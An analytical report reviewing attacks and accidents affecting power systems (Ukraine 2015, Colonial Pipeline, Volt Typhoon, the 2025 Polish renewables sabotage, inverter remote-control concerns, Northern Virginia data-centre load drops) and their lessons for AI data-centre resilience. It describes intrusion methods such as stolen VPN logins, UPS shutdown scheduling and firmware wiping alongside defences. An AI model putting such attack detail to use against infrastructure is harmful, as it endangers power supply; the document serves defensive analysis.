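Office staff received emails that seemed to come from a trusted source, with Word or Excel files attached. When opened, the files asked the user to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Anyone who agreed installed BlackEnergy 3, a tool that let the attackers control the computer remotely. According to SANS and E-ISAC, this step exploited no software flaw. CISA, however, only suspects that BlackEnergy provided the first way in.

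The attackers then stayed for more than six months. They collected passwords, took over the directory that controls who can log in to what, and worked like ordinary employees. They also found the VPN connections from the office network to the control network. The companies had separated the two networks, but the VPN apparently required only a username and password, so a stolen login was enough to cross.

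The attackers needed the time partly because each company used a different make of control software. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment. Anyone could have done some of the research, because suppliers had posted equipment types and versions online.

The attackers reached the control networks through the companies' own remote access, and neither account says they used a supplier's connection. Even so, CISA advised utilities not to allow permanent vendor connections into control networks, and SANS and E-ISAC expected later attackers to try getting in through connections from trusted outside firms.

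### Why the breakers obeyed

On the day of the attack, the attackers took over operators' workstations or ran control software from their own computers over the VPN. They opened the breakers with the same commands an operator would use and locked the operators out.

The attackers did not need a flaw in the power equipment to open the breakers. The control software treated anyone with a valid login as an operator, and opening a breaker is a routine operation. The substation equipment could not distinguish an attacker's commands from an operator's. SANS and E-ISAC found no sign that the attackers had exploited flaws in any of the three control systems, so installing every available update would not have stopped this stage of the attack. Allowing only approved programs to run would not have stopped it either, because some of the remote-control tools were already approved.

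Automatic protection would not have helped much. Protective relays are designed to open breakers when something goes wrong, and an open breaker is the safe position for most equipment, so there is no reason to design them to block a command to disconnect.

The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers, flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls, and corrupted the built-in software of devices that carried commands to the substations. Dispatchers could no longer close the breakers from their screens, so staff had to operate the equipment by hand on site. This restored power within hours, but restoring remote control took much longer. All three companies were still running under constraints two months later, when CISA published its account.

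### The UPS outage

The attackers also targeted backup power, which is the detail most relevant to data centres. According to CISA, they reportedly used the remote management interface of the UPS units that supported servers to schedule disconnects. SANS and E-ISAC say that in at least one company the attackers reconfigured a UPS so that the company's own buildings or server rooms would lose power after the blackout. The American team thought the attackers wanted to hinder restoration. The evidence for this step is weaker than for the attack on the breakers, because it rests mainly on what staff told investigators.

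Scheduling a UPS to switch off is an ordinary function, useful for planned maintenance. The attackers in the 2015 case do not seem to have needed flaws like those researchers later found in Vertiv and APC products. The function was harmful because they used it to cut UPS output during a blackout. On a normal day, staff could investigate the loss of output with the lights and computers still working, but during a blackout they may lose the systems they need to respond.

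If an intruder switched off the output of a data centre's UPS, a generator could start normally and still not supply the servers until someone restarted the UPS or routed power around it. Even in an AI training hall whose servers have no UPS, losing the UPS units that support network equipment and control computers could leave staff unable to monitor the hall as it heated up.

### What could have stopped each stage

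SANS and E-ISAC matched defences to the attackers' methods. The table fits the main ones to the four stages of an attack.

| Stage | What the attackers did | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Sent documents that installed malware when staff enabled macros | Testing attachments in an isolated environment before staff open them |
| Crossing | Used stolen passwords on the VPN | A second proof of identity for remote logins |
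| Physical action | Opened breakers through operators' software | Limits on what each workstation can operate, and a confirmation step |
| Effect | Cut backup power and blocked remote recovery | Building systems kept off the control network, spare devices and practised manual operation |

The second proof of identity would probably have made the most difference, because the attackers depended on passwords at the one point where the networks met. Even so, an intruder who controls an employee's computer may be able to use a connection after the employee has logged in. Limits on each workstation reduce the damage from a single stolen session, but the attackers worked at several sites at once. SANS and E-ISAC also warn that an attacker who met such limits might bypass the workstation and send commands directly to the equipment.

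### Colonial Pipeline: a shutdown by choice

An attack can also stop physical operations without reaching the controls. On 7 May 2021, criminals used ransomware to lock office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. According to the chief executive's testimony to Congress (Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*), an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m., a supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline. They feared that the malware would spread to the control network, if it had not already.

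The attackers got in through an old VPN account that the company had not meant to keep in use. Blount confirmed that the account required only a password in a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). He also said the company probably did not know for days whether the attackers had reached the controls. A month after the attack, the investigators the company had hired had not confirmed any evidence that the attackers had reached them.

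Colonial returned some local lines to manual operation within hours and began restarting the full system on the evening of 12 May. By then there were fuel shortages and panic-buying. The company paid a ransom of $4.4 million, but the decryption tool it received worked imperfectly, and a month later staff were still restoring finance systems. Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023) notes that the ransomware infected only computers tied to billing. Some reports suggested that the loss of billing was another reason for the shutdown, but Colonial has described the shutdown as a precaution to protect operations.

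Either explanation could apply to a data centre. A colocation business needs meter readings to bill its tenants, and an operator with ransomware in its offices may be unable to prove that the cooling controls have not been compromised. Good segmentation would help even if the attackers never tried to cross it, because reliable records of traffic between the networks would let the operator keep running with more confidence. Colonial had to stop partly because it did not know how far the attackers had got.

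A voluntary shutdown would at least let the operator control how quickly demand fell. If a 500 MW campus took 15 minutes to stop, as Colonial did, demand would fall by about 33 MW a minute. The grid could adjust to this decline much more easily than to a sudden loss, especially if the operator called the utility first.

### Volt Typhoon: access held in reserve

The attackers in Ukraine used their access within a year. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-linked group that spent ten months inside the utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, has kept its access to some American networks for much longer without causing a known outage. Its methods resemble the later part of the Ukrainian intrusion. CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from February 2024, says the group typically enters through a flaw in an internet-facing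 device such as a firewall, then relies on stolen administrator accounts and tools already in the network. It rarely uses malware. It returns to the same victims to collect fresh passwords, in one case twice in nine months.

The agencies confirmed one case in which the group had moved into a control system and was in a position to reach a second. They also saw it test default passwords on operational technology. The advisory lists tampering with the heating, ventilation and air conditioning of server rooms among the disruptions that such access could allow. That is a direct link to data centres, but the agencies reported no case of the group doing this.

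Littleton's utility was an unlikely target. It serves two towns with a combined population of about 15,000 and owns no transmission lines, Lyons reports in The Register. The FBI told its general manager in November 2023 that the utility was one of 200 victims, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. The intruders had entered through a firewall weakness and then posed as a legitimate employee. CBS News reports that they never gained operational control, and that investigators watched them for a time with the utility's permission. China denies hacking American infrastructure.

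It is less clear what kept the intruders from the controls. MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, which summarises an article from the trade site Dark Reading, credits the utility's segmentation. However, Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* lists office and control traffic on the same network as one of the utility's problems, and says the intruders were active "close to the utility's OT". Both could be true if only part of the network was properly divided. The Dragos case study is marketing from the company that sold the utility its monitoring system, but it also says that the utility changed its network design afterwards. The intruders had also been collecting data on the control systems, which would have been useful for a later attack.

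In July 2025 Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency (NSA) said Volt Typhoon had "really failed" to stay hidden in American infrastructure, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was 'not successful' at persisting in critical infrastructure*. An FBI official said publicity had forced Chinese hackers to pull back and change their methods. But in February 2026 Dragos said a group closely matching Volt Typhoon had broken into American electricity, oil and gas companies during 2025, according to press coverage reposted by SoylentNews. Its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, who also co-wrote the SANS and E-ISAC report on Ukraine, said the intruders were getting "inside the control loop". He said another group supplies them with access by quickly exploiting new flaws in the devices contractors and remote workers use to connect. Dragos has an interest in selling protection, and the coverage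 names no victims.

Findings from October 2026 make it unlikely that the campaign had ended. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports research by the telecoms company Lumen on a covert network of hijacked routers and business systems. Volt Typhoon began building it before American authorities disrupted an earlier network in December 2023, and used it more heavily afterwards. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, says that each connection took a new path through up to six networks and devices, so blocking the addresses used in one attack would do little to stop the next.

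The group's targets matter even more for data centres. It used this network to attack systems that companies use to manage many computers or network connections from one place. An intruder who controls such a system has administrator access from the start and can skip much of the work that took months in Ukraine. A contractor might use a similar system to look after equipment at several data centres, although Lumen's published findings include no attack on cooling or power controls.

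Other official warnings from 2026 concern different Chinese groups. In August the Justice Department seized domains used by QTFY, whose targets included utility companies, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. In October American and allied agencies issued an advisory on Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company that they say supports hacking campaigns. In ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, CISA's Chris Butera says that actors linked to Beijing are embedding themselves in infrastructure, including operational technology, so that they can disrupt it later. This official judgement about intent came more than a year after the NSA's optimistic one.

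### How far the comparison with Ukraine holds

A modern data centre resembles a Ukrainian electricity distributor in 2015 in several ways. Its office network usually has some link to its controls, and one control screen can operate a lot of equipment. Many of its devices carry out any valid command. Its UPS units have remote management interfaces, and it may depend on small communications devices that are hard to replace quickly. Suppliers also tend to publicise large projects, which can reveal to outsiders what equipment a site uses.

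Technicians on an AI campus can walk to a breaker or a chiller, whereas the Ukrainian distributors had substations spread over whole regions. But the technicians may have only minutes to act, and the person who knows a particular controller may work for an outside contractor. Companies can also lose manual skills. BIC Magazine reports that most of the workers who knew how to run Colonial's pipeline by hand had retired or died. A new AI campus may never have had such workers, so its staff would have to learn manual operation through drills.

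Data centres have much more redundancy than a household or shop in western Ukraine. If an intruder opened the breaker that connects a campus to the grid, the batteries and generators should take over, and customers might notice nothing. To stop the computing, an attacker would also have to disable the backup, which is why the UPS step in the 2015 attack is so relevant. Spare equipment works best against faults that strike one machine at a time, and it gives less protection if the same login controls both the main units and the spares.

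A data centre also has stronger automatic protection, but it protects expensive hardware by interrupting service, so an attacker who only wanted an outage might not need to defeat it. As far as published accounts show, the attackers in Ukraine caused an outage without destroying any large power equipment.

Disconnecting one large data centre could also remove more demand from the grid than the whole Ukrainian attack did. If each of the 225,000 Ukrainian customers was using 0.5 to 1 kW (an assumption for scale only), the attackers disconnected roughly 110 to 225 MW. A 500 MW campus uses more than twice the higher figure.

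## Poland 2025 and remotely controlled inverters

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers sabotaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The same day they attacked a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat nearby homes. There were no reported cuts to customers' electricity or heating. The attackers could repeat much the same method from farm to farm, whereas those in Ukraine ten years earlier had to deal with a different make of control software at each company.

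### The same way in at every farm

Each farm connects to the distribution network through an unmanned substation, which staff and contractors usually manage remotely. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, every affected substation used the same make of combined firewall and VPN gateway. Every gateway's login page was exposed to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication. Some gateways had also run for long periods with known vulnerabilities.

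CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers logged in, because the attackers reset all the gateways to factory settings on the day of the attack, which erased many of the records. But it found that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given access to many gateways.

Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments. This gave little protection, because the gateway kept the segments apart and the attackers had administrator rights on it. They probably used those rights to obtain a login that worked in every segment. If no such login had existed, they could have changed the gateway's rules to let themselves through. A data centre that relies on one firewall to separate its contractors, offices and controls has the same weakness.

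Once inside, the attackers damaged four kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | What it does | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote terminal units | Pass readings and commands between the substation and the grid operator | Loaded corrupted firmware or deleted the files |
| Protective relays (in two cases) | Detect faults and signal breakers to open | Deleted files the relays need to run |
| Operator computers | Show the state of the substation on a screen | Ran a wiper, which is malware that destroys files |
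| Serial device servers | Connect older equipment to the network | Reset them, changed the passwords and made them unreachable |

Much of this equipment still had default passwords. At some farms, the main make of remote terminal unit could check that new firmware was genuine, but nobody had turned the check on. A flaw could have let the attackers bypass it anyway. The relays' manufacturer recommends a setup that would have disabled the account the attackers used.

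The destruction was at least partly automated, and a small difference between sites could stop it. Where an operator computer had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to crack the password and the computer was not destroyed.

The farms kept generating because the attackers broke their communications equipment but not their generating equipment. The distribution operators could no longer monitor or control the farms once the remote terminal units were out of action, but wind turbines and solar farms have their own controllers, which can keep running without instructions from the operators.

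Officials disagreed about how close Poland came to a blackout. The Record quotes a senior minister who said the attack came "very close" to causing one, while the prime minister said the system was never at risk. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation at the farms, but says losing all 30 at once would not have destabilised the grid at the time. Its assessment is more detailed than the politicians' statements, and the transmission operator also found no effect on stability.

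### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The attackers briefly stopped generation at the smaller of the two heat and power plants, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska described this incident only in August 2026, after tracing the attackers' unusual route, which began at one of the wind farms.

Substations often have a mobile router as a main or backup link to the distribution operator. Its SIM card connects to a private mobile network that the operator manages for its own equipment, separate from the public internet. The operator required messages to and from the remote terminal unit to travel over a serial cable, which makes it harder for an intruder at a substation to attack the operator's systems. But the operator had no rules for the router's administration page, and at this wind farm the page was accessible from the network behind the compromised gateway.

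The router gave the attackers access to other organisations' devices on the private network. One was a controller at the heat and power plant, which still had its default password and was connected to the plant's control network. The attackers explored that network for about a week. They also tried and failed to log in to the plant's firewall with a username linked to a company that installs remote-control systems at renewable energy sites.

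On 29 December the attackers stopped several of the plant's programmable logic controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30 a.m., while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and loading backup copies of their programs. The outage was short, but the resets deleted the controllers' logs.

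This case matters to an AI campus with its own turbines because the attackers stopped a working turbine through a link that existed only to exchange data with the grid operator. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route. It found that similar network settings were common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad. It therefore advises companies that do not control such a network to trust it no more than the internet. Suppliers of generators and batteries may also use mobile links to monitor equipment, and a customer may not know which other devices share the network.

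The attack on the larger plant, which heats nearly half a million customers, failed at an earlier stage. Intruders had been in its network as early as March 2025 and were particularly interested in its industrial control systems. On the day of the attack, they used the system that manages the plant's office computers to spread a wiper. Security software stopped it on more than 100 machines where it had already started to run, and a second attempt with a modified version failed too.

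### Who carried out the attack

All the published attributions point to Russia, but to different groups. CERT Polska matched the servers and hijacked routers used in the attack to a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra, which is linked to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. No earlier public report had connected that group with a destructive attack.

ESET, the security company whose software blocked the wiper, attributes it with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group usually linked to Russian military intelligence. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm and which Dragos also blames for the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

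ESET based its attribution to Sandworm on the design of the wiper, the way the attackers spread it and their choice of target. CERT Polska also saw similarities with Sandworm's tools but considered them too general to identify the group. The two conclusions may be compatible, because ESET could not see how the attackers first gained access and says another group may have done this for Sandworm.

In July 2026 Britain and the EU's member states jointly blamed the FSB's Centre 16, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*. The EU diplomatic service's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* says that Centre 16 sabotaged Polish infrastructure, including heat and power plants. Both statements support CERT Polska's attribution, but neither gives technical evidence. The British announcement also says that 500,000 people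 could have lost electricity. It does not explain the figure, which is close to the number of customers who get heat from the larger plant.

If the FSB attribution is right, a group known mainly for gaining access to energy companies has now used that access for sabotage. American officials fear Volt Typhoon will do the same.

### What standard designs change

Dragos argues that standardised configurations let attackers repeat an attack across many sites. The Polish evidence and an earlier case from Denmark support this. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study by the consultancy DNV for the European solar trade association, describes attacks on 22 Danish energy companies in May 2023. The first wave exploited a flaw in one make of firewall. A shared monitoring service noticed the pattern, and the service and the companies acted quickly enough to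 prevent widespread disruption.

AI data centre developers also repeat designs so that they can order equipment in bulk, train contractors once and build the next campus faster. But this could leave several campuses with identical controllers, settings and service accounts. The 30 Polish farms were too small for their loss to endanger the grid, whereas six campuses of 500 MW each would total 3 GW.

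Those campuses would probably be harder to break into than the farms. Claroty's survey found few data centre controls directly on the internet, and a large campus is likely to have more security staff than an unmanned substation. A standard design can also help defenders, because they can test a fix once and install it everywhere.

The main danger is shared passwords and administrator accounts, which sites can avoid even if their equipment is identical. The operator computers that survived in Poland did so because they had a different password. A flaw in the equipment itself is harder to contain, since unique passwords may not stop an attacker who can bypass the login.

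### Reports of disabled Deye inverters

The attackers in Poland had to break in, but a manufacturer may already have legitimate remote control of its products. Inverters, the best-known example, convert direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. Their software determines how much power they deliver and when they disconnect.

In November 2024, some American owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye reported that their units had stopped working and displayed a message. According to EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements. Sol-Ark, an American brand, sells inverters that contain Deye's hardware and software. The affected units seem to have been Deye models that reached American customers without going through Sol-Ark.

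An early report, heise online's *Photovoltaics*, described the failed inverters as Sol-Ark products, but the technology blog BornCity published a correction saying that no Sol-Ark inverters were affected. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

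Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had displayed a pop-up message, all of them in the United States. It denied remotely controlling or affecting the devices in any way.

Deye confirms that the messages appeared, and several reports say that inverters stopped working. It is much less clear whether anyone at Deye sent a command to shut them down, or how many units failed. BornCity says that only inverters without an internet connection would keep working, which, if true, would point to a remote trigger. However, a sales restriction built into the software could perhaps have stopped the units without anyone sending a command that day.

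Either explanation should concern a buyer, because both would mean that a commercial restriction had stopped equipment the customer already owned. A data centre operator could reduce this risk by checking whether the contract allows the supplier to disable equipment remotely, and whether the software includes location or licence checks.

An outsider might also take over the manufacturer's access. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes flaws in management platforms run by Deye and another company, Solarman. It reports that the platforms covered 195 GW of solar capacity, or a fifth of the world's solar output. That is less than a third of peak demand on the Eastern Interconnection alone, so the paper is wrong to claim that it could power the entire United States. The companies had reportedly fixed the flaws by July 2024, but the finding shows how much capacity an attacker might reach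 through a few central systems.

### Reports of undocumented communication devices

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found that some Chinese-made solar inverters contained communication devices not listed in the product documents. The experts take apart equipment that connects to the grid to check it for security problems. One source said that over the previous nine months they had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. An edited version of the report appears in The Watch, a magazine for military and security professionals.

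A hidden radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall and get into the equipment. Reuters' two unnamed sources said this could have catastrophic consequences, and one said it amounted to a built-in way to physically destroy the grid.

The public evidence is much too weak to support that claim. Reuters's sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. The Reuters report does not establish that any of the devices could receive commands or change an inverter's output. A radio could also be there for an innocent reason, for example because the manufacturer uses the same circuit board in several models.

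pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) said it could not verify the claims. The security specialist Bruce Schneier also wanted more details and named sources. In Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, he calls the article "short on fact and long on innuendo".

The US Department of Energy did not confirm the discoveries, but it told Reuters that manufacturers did not always disclose what their products could do. It said undisclosed functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to know about them. The sources had not named any manufacturer. Huawei, the largest inverter manufacturer, declined to comment.

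According to DW, there is no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has still added foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment it considers a security risk, according to SunSpec's *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance*.

### How much capacity would threaten Europe's grid

The DNV study for SolarPower Europe suggests, based on simulations, that a targeted compromise of 3 GW of solar capacity could significantly affect Europe's grid. That is less than 1 per cent of the 338 GW Europe had at the end of 2024. More than a dozen manufacturers, both Western and non-Western, each control well over 3 GW. Some large plant operators, installers and service companies are also critical.

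Several assumptions lie behind the study's assessment of risk:

- Anyone with remote access can start or stop an inverter, change its settings and replace its software.
- Many inverters communicate with servers outside the EU.
- Small installers and service companies have limited security expertise.
- About 70 per cent of home and small business systems are online.

DNV describes its assumption of full access as a worst case and says that many brands restrict what outsiders can do. However, it deliberately chose a cautious figure of 70 per cent for the share of small systems online, which it thinks is actually above 90 per cent. It also says that leading manufacturers generally keep their data in the EU or in other places with strong legal protection.

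The 3 GW figure is about equal to the fast reserve that operators in continental Europe keep to cover the sudden loss of large power stations. If the connected machines are rated at 300 GW and have an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the formula for the rate of change of frequency gives an initial fall of about 0.06 Hz per second after a 3 GW loss. Without any response, frequency would take about 40 seconds to drop from 50 Hz to 47.5 Hz, the point at which European rules require inverters to disconnect. The reserves should act well before then.

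A loss of 3 GW would therefore use up the main safety margin, but would not necessarily cause a blackout. It would be more dangerous if the grid were already under stress, if the affected inverters were concentrated in one region, or if the attacker also changed how those inverters supported local voltage. SolarPower Europe warns that a large enough disturbance could push voltage or frequency outside the permitted range and cause other generators to disconnect.

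Experts who spoke to Reuters put the threshold at 3 to 4 GW, but DW quotes an estimate of roughly 10 GW. The estimates may be for different grid conditions or levels of disruption. An attacker who switched off 3 GW of panels would remove that much power only in strong sunshine, and none at night.

SolarPower Europe, which sponsored the study, has commercial interests on both sides of the issue. It wants solar power to expand, but the study recommends limiting remote control from outside the EU and other trusted countries, which could help some manufacturers against Chinese competitors. SolarPower Europe's board adopted the study, and an industry group called the European Inverter Forum gave technical input. The study found that Western manufacturers also exceed the threshold, which is a reason not to treat this only as a problem with China.

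The study, published in April 2025, said there had been no significant attacks on solar infrastructure. In the Polish attack eight months later, the attackers entered through the farms' own gateways, and CERT Polska reports no misuse of a manufacturer's access. The attack therefore confirms the study's concern about weak security at solar sites but does not test its scenario of a compromised manufacturer.

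### Batteries and turbines at an AI campus

An AI campus may have gas turbines, large batteries and the inverters that connect them. Contracts for this equipment are rarely public, so it is hard to know who can control it at a particular site. Solar power is the best-documented comparison.

Manufacturers' access to solar equipment depends heavily on the size of the plant. According to the DNV study, the manufacturer normally keeps remote access to home and small business systems. At plants above 1 MW, it usually has no direct access once engineers have tested the plant and put it into service. The plant operator's control system checks incoming and outgoing commands, but the manufacturer still provides firmware updates and often helps with faults.

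A well-run AI campus should look more like the large plants, but size does not guarantee good security. DNV's assessors found default passwords at all types of solar plant, and large plants often lacked network segmentation. A manufacturer that cannot log in may still influence the equipment through its updates, which SolarPower Europe treats as a delayed form of control. An operator that closes the remote connection but installs updates without checking them removes only part of the risk.

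Suppliers have practical reasons for wanting access. Inverter manufacturers use it to improve performance, fix security flaws and find faults, and service companies may need to change settings. A battery supplier that guarantees capacity for years will want temperature and charging records to tell whether a loss of capacity comes from a defect or from how the customer used the battery. A turbine supplier can look for signs of wear in vibration and temperature readings and arrange a repair before a part fails.

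Most of this work needs readings from the equipment, and only some of it requires sending commands. A supplier that can only receive data cannot stop a turbine, and neither can an intruder who steals its login. If the supplier's access were limited in this way, the operator would have to make urgent changes itself or give the supplier control for a particular job.

Cutting off the supplier completely would have several drawbacks. Some solar manufacturers limit their warranties if the customer's inverter is offline, and a battery or turbine contract could contain a similar condition. Faults might take longer to diagnose, especially if the site's staff do not know the equipment well, and security updates could arrive late. A battery that earns money by helping to balance the grid may also need a link to an outside company that tells it when to charge and discharge.

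A supplier may cut its remote connection even if the operator wants to keep it. According to SolarPower Europe, the wind turbine manufacturer Nordex cut all communication with wind farms after an attack on its office systems in March 2022, and the service company Deutsche Windtechnik did the same after a separate attack. Both companies were trying to protect their customers. A campus that relies on the supplier to run its turbines and batteries could then have to choose between operating them with little support and shutting them down.

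Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant restarted the controllers quickly because they had backup copies of the programs. This suggests that an operator should keep such copies on site. If only the supplier holds the current programs for a campus's turbines, and the supplier is also under attack, recovery could take much longer.

The effect of losing on-site generation depends on the campus's connection to the grid. A campus that uses 500 MW and gets 300 MW from its own turbines normally takes the other 200 MW from the grid. If an intruder stopped all the turbines, demand from the grid could jump to 500 MW unless batteries took over or the site reduced its computing. A grid connection built for only 200 MW could not safely supply that, and its protection equipment might disconnect the campus. A site with no grid connection would have only its batteries and any spare generators.

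A battery can change a campus's demand from the grid by up to twice its rated power. If a 100 MW battery switches from charging at full power to discharging at full power, demand falls by 200 MW. An inverter can make this change very quickly. Charging and discharging are both normal operations, so protection designed to prevent overheating or overcharging might not stop an intruder from switching between them.

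## Northern Virginia: data centres that leave the grid together

Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a fault on one power line in Northern Virginia led dozens of data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same time. All three were accidents. A surge-protection device failed in the first, a tree struck the line in the second and a conductor came loose in the third. They are the best evidence of what an attack on many sites at once could do to a grid, because generators and power lines respond to a loss of demand in the same way whatever its cause.

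Grid regulators call this customer-initiated load reduction, meaning that the customer's own equipment, not the utility's, caused the drop in demand. The utility here is Dominion Energy, and PJM runs the wider grid, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. The largest of the three events cut demand on that grid by about 3,800 MW, more than seven 500 MW campuses would use.

### Six dips in 82 seconds

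At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt (kV) line and caused a permanent short circuit. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, relays isolated the line within 42 milliseconds, then tried to reconnect it. Utilities set lines up this way because most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as a lightning flashover or a branch that touches the wire and falls away. The two ends of the line made their first attempt together and the next two separately, causing five more faults. The relays correctly cleared all six faults, which happened within 82 seconds.

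During each fault, voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal. The longest dip lasted 66 milliseconds, and the six together lasted about a third of a second. That was enough to affect data centres. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, tells planners who are unsure of a site's settings to assume it will disconnect if voltage stays below 75 per cent of normal for 20 milliseconds. All six dips in Virginia were deeper and longer than that. The ERCOT figure comes from *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a Power Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services.

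NERC talked to the data centres' owners and found three main patterns of response.

| Equipment or setting | What it does in a dip | How demand returns to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Battery UPS, either central (2 to 5 MW each) or in the racks (3 to 4 kW each) | The battery takes over at once | Automatically, soon after the voltage recovers |
| Rotary UPS | A flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts | Usually by hand |
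| Dip counter, which can be added to a battery UPS | Moves the site to backup after a set number of dips, typically three in a minute | By hand |

The dip counters account for most of the loss. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off the grid for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it data centre demand, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it.

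A counter makes sense for one building. Repeated dips suggest that the supply is unreliable, the batteries last only minutes, and the cooling plant is also sensitive to voltage, so moving to generators early is the cautious choice. The utility's attempts to reconnect the line made sense too. Savalia argues that the fault lay in the combination, since nobody had coordinated the counters with the reconnection sequence. *Large Load Disturbance Events*, another study from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), compares this with the North American blackout of 2003, when generator protection settings that were each reasonable in isolation disconnected a huge amount of generation at once.

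The loss of demand raised the grid's frequency to 60.047 Hz, and it took about four minutes to settle back to 60 Hz. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage by supplying reactive power. NERC did not consider either rise high enough to threaten reliability.

Each site was small. Bauer (2025), in the NERC presentation *Data Center Event*, counts about 60 separate points of data centre demand at 25 to 30 substations. Demand at each point fell by between 2 and 85 MW, averaging about 25 MW. Blunt and Hiller (2026), in *A New Threat to Power Grids*, put the number of data centres at about 70.

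The second event came on 17 February 2025, when a tree hit a 230 kV line. Dominion put the loss at 1,800 MW in a presentation summarised in the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025), while PJM put it at about 1,500 MW. Blunt and Hiller count about 40 data centres leaving the grid this time. If their counts for both events are right, the average loss per site roughly doubled in seven months. According to Power Magazine, NERC recorded two losses of more than 1,000 MW across North America during 2025 and many more above 100 MW.

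### July 2026: two waves

The third and largest event began at 7:56 a.m. on Wednesday 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents PJM's measurements and Dominion's preliminary findings. Dominion thinks badly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. Relays again worked as designed and cleared every fault within about 50 milliseconds.

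Dominion's timeline shows one immediate attempt to reconnect the line and others about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, almost the same sequence as in 2024. Any counter set to three dips in a minute would have reached its limit at the 16-second attempt, as in 2024. Dominion logged the first loss of demand, 2,970 MW, eight seconds after that attempt. This timing makes the counters a likely cause, but the preliminary findings do not mention them. PJM attributes the loss more generally to poor voltage ride-through.

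The loss then raised the voltage, and the high voltage led more data centres to disconnect. Dominion timed this second wave of 1,099 MW at 7:57:40. The last two attempts to reconnect the line had failed 10 and 15 seconds earlier, so new voltage dips may also have contributed.

The published totals do not quite agree. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but demand fell by 3,779 MW across PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205, and by 3,869 MW in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579. Part of the difference could be because demand elsewhere in PJM was rising that morning, which would hide some of the loss, or because some data centres returned to the grid before others left.

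The times are harder to reconcile, because PJM recorded its low point at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. Control rooms receive some measurements with a delay, which might account for the gap, but we found no published explanation. PJM's rounded figure of 3,800 MW is the most useful one. Early accounts such as Henry's gave roughly 3,000 MW, which is close to the size of the first wave alone.

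Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Within half a minute, the power flowing out of PJM to neighbouring grids rose from 2,119 to 5,304 MW, so the neighbours absorbed much of the surplus. PJM told generators to reduce their output and brought its imbalance back within the permitted range in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes allowed. The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour.

PJM reported no significant reliability impacts but acknowledged large swings in voltage and frequency. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee, said the fault was normal and the data centres had disconnected too early. Uptime Intelligence's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) is more alarming, saying that one line's failure threatened to destabilise the largest grid region in the United States. The frequency measurements support PJM's milder account. The second wave is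 more worrying, because it shows that one loss of demand can cause another.

### From lost megawatts to a rise in frequency

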